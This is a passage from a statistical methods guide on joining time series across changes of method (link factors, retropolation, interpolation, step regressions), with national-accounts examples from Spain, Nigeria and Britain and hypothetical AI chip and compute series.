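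Recomputing is the best option because it doesn't require estimating the artefact. In *Time Series Consistency*, part of the United Nations climate panel's guidance for national greenhouse gas inventories, Witi, Romano and colleagues (2019) recommend that a government recalculate the whole series in most cases when it changes a model's inputs or equations. They recommend an overlap when nobody can apply the new instrument to earlier years, as with estimates of land clearing from successive satellites.

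Deflating a published cost again takes two steps. The analyst first converts it back to the dollars of the year the money was spent, using the paper's own price index, and then converts that amount to the new base year. Analysts often skip the first step. Suppose a paper gives the cost of a 2022 training run as $50 million in 2020 dollars, and consumer prices stood at 100 in 2020, 112 in 2022 and 118 in 2023. If the paper used consumer prices, the run cost $56 million in 2022 dollars, which is $59 million in 2023 dollars. If it used a computer price index that fell from 100 to 90 between 2020 and 2022, the run cost $45 million in 2022 dollars, which is $47 million in 2023 dollars.

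### Linking two series

Let X be the old series, Y the new one and T a period that both cover. Then

link factor = Y_T / X_T

linked value for an earlier period t = X_t × (Y_T / X_T).

The linked series has the new level at T and the old growth rates before it. An error in either value at T changes the link factor, and therefore every earlier value. If the ratio of new to old is usually 1.1 but happens to be 1.2 at T, all the earlier values will be 9% too high. By the step formula, this error halfway through a ten-year series lowers the fitted growth rate by about 1.3 percentage points a year.

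A longer overlap reduces the problem. If three neighbouring years give ratios of 1.08, 1.10 and 1.12, the geometric mean of all four is 1.12, and the earlier values are only about 2% too high. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the link falls with the square root of the number of periods. A longer overlap also shows whether the ratio is stable. If it rises steadily, no single factor can be right for the earlier years.

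Martin (2025), in *How Not to Backcast Time Series Data*, describes what can go wrong when an agency links series at a single year. In 2014, Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) had to join old data on capital investment to newer data that began in 1997. For each industry and type of asset, it multiplied the entire old series by the ratio of the new to the old value in 1997, then added up the results. The new total raised measured growth in the 1950s, removed a couple of well-known recessions and erased a thirty-year decline in the share of profits in company income, which economists had debated at length.

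Martin blames both the method and the quality of the detailed data, in which investment by one industry often appeared under another. Such errors cancel in a total but not in a sum of linked parts. In this hypothetical case, the old and new totals agree exactly:

| | Link year, old data | Link year, new data | Link factor | 1980, old data | 1980, linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry A | 1 | 5 | 5.00 | 20 | 100 |
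| Industry B | 99 | 95 | 0.96 | 80 | 77 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 | 177 |

The old data recorded 4 units of A's investment under B in the link year. This small error makes A's link factor 5, which is applied to a year when A was much larger. Linking the total directly would leave 1980 at 100. A link factor of 5 is a warning sign, and Martin argues that extraordinary differences between some of the old and new series should have alerted the ONS. The ONS began an investigation after his earlier paper on the subject, but the revised figures were still in the national accounts in June 2025.

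### Carrying growth rates back or spreading the gap

A link factor is exact for a change of unit, because the ratio between the units is the same every year. But many gaps between series opened gradually. If BEA began to count Nvidia's missing exports, linking the new GDP series to the old one with a single factor would raise estimated US output in 1990 by the same percentage as output today, although Nvidia did not yet exist.

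Economic historians call this kind of link retropolation. The main alternative, interpolation, keeps the old series' value in its own benchmark year, when statisticians measured the economy in most detail, and spreads the gap over the years in between:

interpolated value = X_t × (Y_T / X_T)^(t/T),

where t counts the years since the old benchmark and T is the number of years from the old benchmark to the new one. Retropolation is right if the old series was too low by the same percentage all along. Interpolation is right if the old series started out correct and drifted away at a constant rate.

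*Mismeasuring Long Run Growth* (Prados de la Escosura, 2014) uses Nigeria to show how much the choice between retropolation and interpolation can matter. In 2014, Nigeria moved the base year of its accounts from 1990 to 2010, which raised its GDP for 2013 by 89%. Retropolation would raise GDP in every earlier year by 89% and leave growth rates unchanged. Interpolation would keep the original 1990 figure and add about 2.8 percentage points to annual growth between 1990 and 2013.

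Prados de la Escosura's main case is Spain, whose statisticians have introduced a new benchmark every few years since 1958. Each new benchmark usually covers more activities and so gives a higher GDP. Retropolation, which rescales the older series to match the newer one where they meet, multiplies these revisions together. In *Splicing National Accounts, 1958–2015* (2017), he calculates that seven link factors raise GDP for 1970 to 28.4% above the figure in the accounts of the time. About half of that increase, on a logarithmic scale, comes from a single link of 1.138 between the 1964 and 1970 benchmarks, when Spain switched international accounting standards.

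The choice of method changes measured growth in most periods. The table gives Prados de la Escosura's figures for average annual real GDP growth under the two methods.

| Period | Retropolation | Interpolation | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958–1964 | 6.2% | 5.9% | −0.3 |
| 1964–1970 | 6.2% | 6.4% | +0.2 |
| 1970–1980 | 3.7% | 4.9% | +1.2 |
| 1980–1986 | 1.5% | 1.9% | +0.4 |
| 1986–1995 | 3.2% | 3.7% | +0.5 |
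| 1995–2000 | 4.0% | 4.1% | +0.1 |
| 1958–2000 | 4.0% | 4.5% | +0.5 |

Spain's economy grew about 5.2-fold over the 42 years to 2000 when estimated by retropolation, and 6.4-fold by interpolation. Interpolation also makes the slowdown after the 1960s boom look much milder.

Splicing explains only part of this difference. For 1964–1980, the interpolated series also uses replacement figures for industry and construction, which are calculated by deflating output and inputs separately and grow faster than the official ones. The years 1986–1995 give a cleaner comparison. The two benchmark series differed by 4.4% in 1995, and spreading that gap over nine years adds about 0.5 percentage points a year, which matches the table.

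The truth often lies between the two methods. In a working paper from BBVA Research, de la Fuente (2013), in *A mixed splicing procedure for economic time series*, lets the analyst choose the share ρ of the final gap that already existed in the benchmark year. The correction to the logarithm of the old series is then

ln(Y_T / X_T) × ρ^((T − t)/T),

which grows faster and faster towards the link, as it would if the old series had missed a fast-growing sector. Suppose the old series rises from 100 to 200 in ten years and the new one gives 240 for the tenth.

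| Method | Starting value | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Retropolation | 120 | 7.2% |
| Mixed, ρ = 0.5 | 110 | 8.2% |
| Interpolation | 100 | 9.2% |

Prados de la Escosura's objection that any value of ρ is arbitrary holds when there is no outside evidence. De la Fuente's work on Spanish employment shows how such evidence can narrow the choice. One revision raised the number of jobs in 2000 by 7.55%, mostly because a better survey found more part-time workers. The statistics office spread the gap over the five years since 1995, which made labour productivity appear to fall. The old survey had probably missed part-time workers in 1995 too, so de la Fuente set ρ at 0.9.

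For 1955, De la Fuente did the opposite. Retropolation would have raised employment by 13%. About half of the gap came from part-time work and half from a switch from counting workers to counting jobs. But part-time contracts were much rarer in the 1950s, and only 0.55% of active workers in the 1950 census reported a second occupation. A bank's independent estimate of jobs in 1955 was also much closer to the old figure. He therefore set ρ at 0.1.

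Spain's statistics office now divides the gap by cause. It applies changes of definition back through the old series and spreads only the remainder over time, because it doesn't know when the other differences arose. Analysts of AI data should divide the gap in the same way. They can apply a change of number format or counting convention to every earlier value, but should phase in a correction for an activity that has grown from almost nothing.

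### Estimating the step in a regression

If the two series never overlap, the analyst can estimate the effect of the new method along with the trend:

y_t = a + bt + sD_t + e_t,

where y is the logarithm of the published value, D is 0 under the old method and 1 under the new one, s is the step and e is the error. For the ten-value example series, in which a new unit multiplies the last five values by 8, this regression gives a step of 0.90 and a slope of 0.14, both exactly right. Without the step variable, the slope was 0.28.

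This correction makes the slope less precise. Time and the step variable rise together, with a correlation of 0.87 in this example, so much of the movement in y could belong to either. Including the step multiplies the variance of the slope by

1 / [1 − 3f(1 − f)],

where f is the fraction of the series before the step. For a step in the middle, that is a factor of 4, and the exact figure for ten values is 4.1. The standard error therefore doubles. A step one tenth of the way through raises the variance by only 37%.

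| Treatment of the example series | Slope | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the last five values by the known factor of 8 | 0.14 | 1.0 |
| Estimate the step | 0.14 | 2.0 |
| Use only the last five values | 0.14 | 2.9 |

Suppose each value also had a random error of about 12%, or 0.05 orders of magnitude. If the conversion factor were known, the 95% interval for the slope would be roughly 0.13 to 0.15 (a doubling time of 2.0 to 2.4 years). If the step had to be estimated, the interval would be 0.11 to 0.17 (1.8 to 2.6 years). Finding the conversion factor in the publisher's documentation is therefore more useful than improving the regression.

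Fitting only the latest regime gives the widest interval but relies on the fewest assumptions. The regression with a step variable uses one slope for both halves, so it averages the two growth rates if growth really changed. A fit to the last five values doesn't depend on the old data. Fitting only the latest regime works better for series with many observations since the last change, such as monthly prices, than for short annual series.

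### A real jump on the same date

Like the tests for breaks, this regression cannot tell how much of a jump came from the new method. If the true series also jumped by r in the same year, the coefficient on D is s + r, and every division with the same sum fits the data equally well. For the example series, at least three accounts are possible:

| Change of unit | Real jump | True growth, year 1 to year 10 | Average a year |
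|---|---|---|---|
| 8-fold | None | 18-fold | 38% |
| 4-fold | 2-fold | 36-fold | 49% |
| None | 8-fold | 146-fold | 74% |

More data of the same kind would not distinguish the three accounts, because they all predict the same published values in every later year. The slope of 0.14 correctly measures growth apart from the jump under all three, but whether a forecaster should expect more jumps depends on which account is true.

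Measuring the same chip in both units creates an overlap that can settle the question. If the ratio is 4, the second row is correct. Survey statisticians create overlaps deliberately by running the old and new methods side by side for a time, which is called a parallel run. Smith (2024), in *Estimation of discontinuities from the introduction of tablet based data collection*, recommends starting with a small trial of the new method next to the normal survey. If the trial shows no major change, the agency extends it, and at the end keeps a small part of the sample on the old method.

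*Measuring discontinuities* (2017), a discussion paper from Statistics Netherlands, reports that in most cases the budget does not allow a parallel run large enough to meet the precision that statisticians have specified. When the Census Bureau changed its question on AI use, for example, it could have put each version to a separate random sample of 1,000 firms. If 10% and 18% had said yes, the estimated difference of 8 percentage points would have had a margin of error of about 3 points.

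Dutch statisticians have used time-series models with a step variable when the old and new methods were not run in parallel. *Intervention analysis with state-space models to estimate discontinuities* (Van den Brakel and Roels, 2010) applies this approach to a redesigned survey of social participation and environmental attitudes. Such a model can let the true trend bend gradually, which is more realistic than a straight line. But it attributes a sudden jump at the redesign to the new method, so the result depends on the assumption that nothing else changed abruptly at that time. This assumption is often doubtful for AI series, because a publisher may adopt a new unit precisely when a new generation of chips makes the old one obsolete.

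### Over-correction

A correction can also remove real progress. Suppose performance doubles every two years, with each new chip generation, and stays flat in between. If the publisher also updates its test with each generation, a cautious analyst might add a step variable for every update. The step variables would then account for every doubling, and the estimated slope would be zero, although performance grew by 41% a year.

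A link factor can do the same when the gap it measures is recent. The model in the earlier example used 6 units of pre-training compute and 3 of post-training compute, so the link factor from a pre-training series to one that includes both is 1.5. Multiplying the compute of all older models by 1.5 would assume that post-training had always been a third of the total. Before September 2024 it was typically about 1%, so the right factor for those models is about 1.01. Using 1.5 instead would hide 0.17 orders of magnitude of real growth.

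Witi and colleagues warn of the same mistake in emissions data. When an aluminium plant changes its process to cut emissions, its managers may also collect data that give a more accurate figure for emissions per tonne. Applying that figure to the years before the change would erase the improvement from the series. Their rule is to use the new figure only from the date of the change and to document why. This is an exception to recalculating the whole series, and to tell whether it applies, the analyst needs to know whether the measurement or the process changed.

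Whether a correction goes too far also depends on the purpose of the series, as with the speed gained from shorter number formats.

### Choosing a correction for its result

Several corrections are often defensible, and an analyst who sees the resulting trends before choosing may pick the one that fits their expectations. Suppose a series requires four decisions, each with two reasonable options, and each choice changes the slope by 0.02 orders of magnitude a year. The sixteen possible versions could then have slopes from 0.10 to 0.18, with doubling times from 3.0 years down to 1.7, and an analyst could publish either extreme and justify every step.

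Prados de la Escosura judges splicing methods partly by how plausible their results are. Retropolation makes Spain's income per head in the mid-nineteenth century similar to France's or higher, while interpolation puts it at about 80% of the French level, which he finds far more plausible. This is useful evidence for interpolation if the belief that Spain was poorer rests on independent sources, such as wages or diets. But a researcher who uses that belief to choose the splice can't then cite the interpolated series as further evidence that Spain was poorer. The comparison also depends on the French series and on price data from 2011, so the splice may not be the cause of an odd result.

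An analyst forecasting AI progress may reject a correction because it makes progress look implausibly slow or fast. It is safer to choose the main correction from the documentation before fitting any trend, and to publish the results under the alternative corrections. Analysts should also search for artefacts as hard when they like a trend as when they don't. If they examine only surprising results, errors that confirm their expectations will stay in the data.

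### What to publish with a trend

Readers can check a trend only if they know how the analyst built the series. The entries below are for a hypothetical series on chip performance per dollar.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit | Peak operations a second with 16-bit numbers, skipped zeros excluded |
| Definition | Performance of one chip divided by its price, without server or electricity |
| Sample rule | All data-centre AI chips with a known launch price, each counted once |
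| Deflator | US consumer price index, 2025 dollars |
| Vintage | Downloaded on 1 October 2026, with data to the end of 2025 |
| Log of revisions | June 2026: replaced four estimated prices, which lowered the slope from 0.15 to 0.14 |
| Range | 0.12 to 0.16 orders of magnitude a year across two number formats, two deflators and two sample rules |

The log of revisions should include the calculation as well as a description of it. Martin cites another economist's finding that the ONS has no record of exactly how it calculated its 2014 revisions. He could analyse the link only from 1970 onwards because of gaps in the public data. The log should also give the size of each revision as a percentage. The ONS charted the effect of its link in current pounds, and because investment prices rose by about 600% between 1970 and 1997, large revisions to the 1970s figures looked small.

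An analyst should report both the range of results across correction choices and the statistical confidence interval. The interval covers random error within one version of the series, so more data will narrow it but may not narrow the range.

To carry the range into a forecast, divide the required growth, in orders of magnitude, by each slope. Suppose a forecaster wants to know when a dollar will buy 100 times as much chip performance as at the end of 2026. That is 2 orders of magnitude:

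| Slope | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 2/0.16 = 12.5 | Mid-2039 |
| 0.14 | 2/0.14 = 14.3 | Early 2041 |
| 0.12 | 2/0.12 = 16.7 | Late 2043 |

If random error widens the range of slopes by 0.02 at each end, the slopes run from 0.10 to 0.18 and the dates from early 2038 to the end of 2046. The late date is almost six years from the central one and the early date only about three, because the calculation divides by the slope. An estimate of "2041, give or take three years" would leave out many of the later dates in the range.
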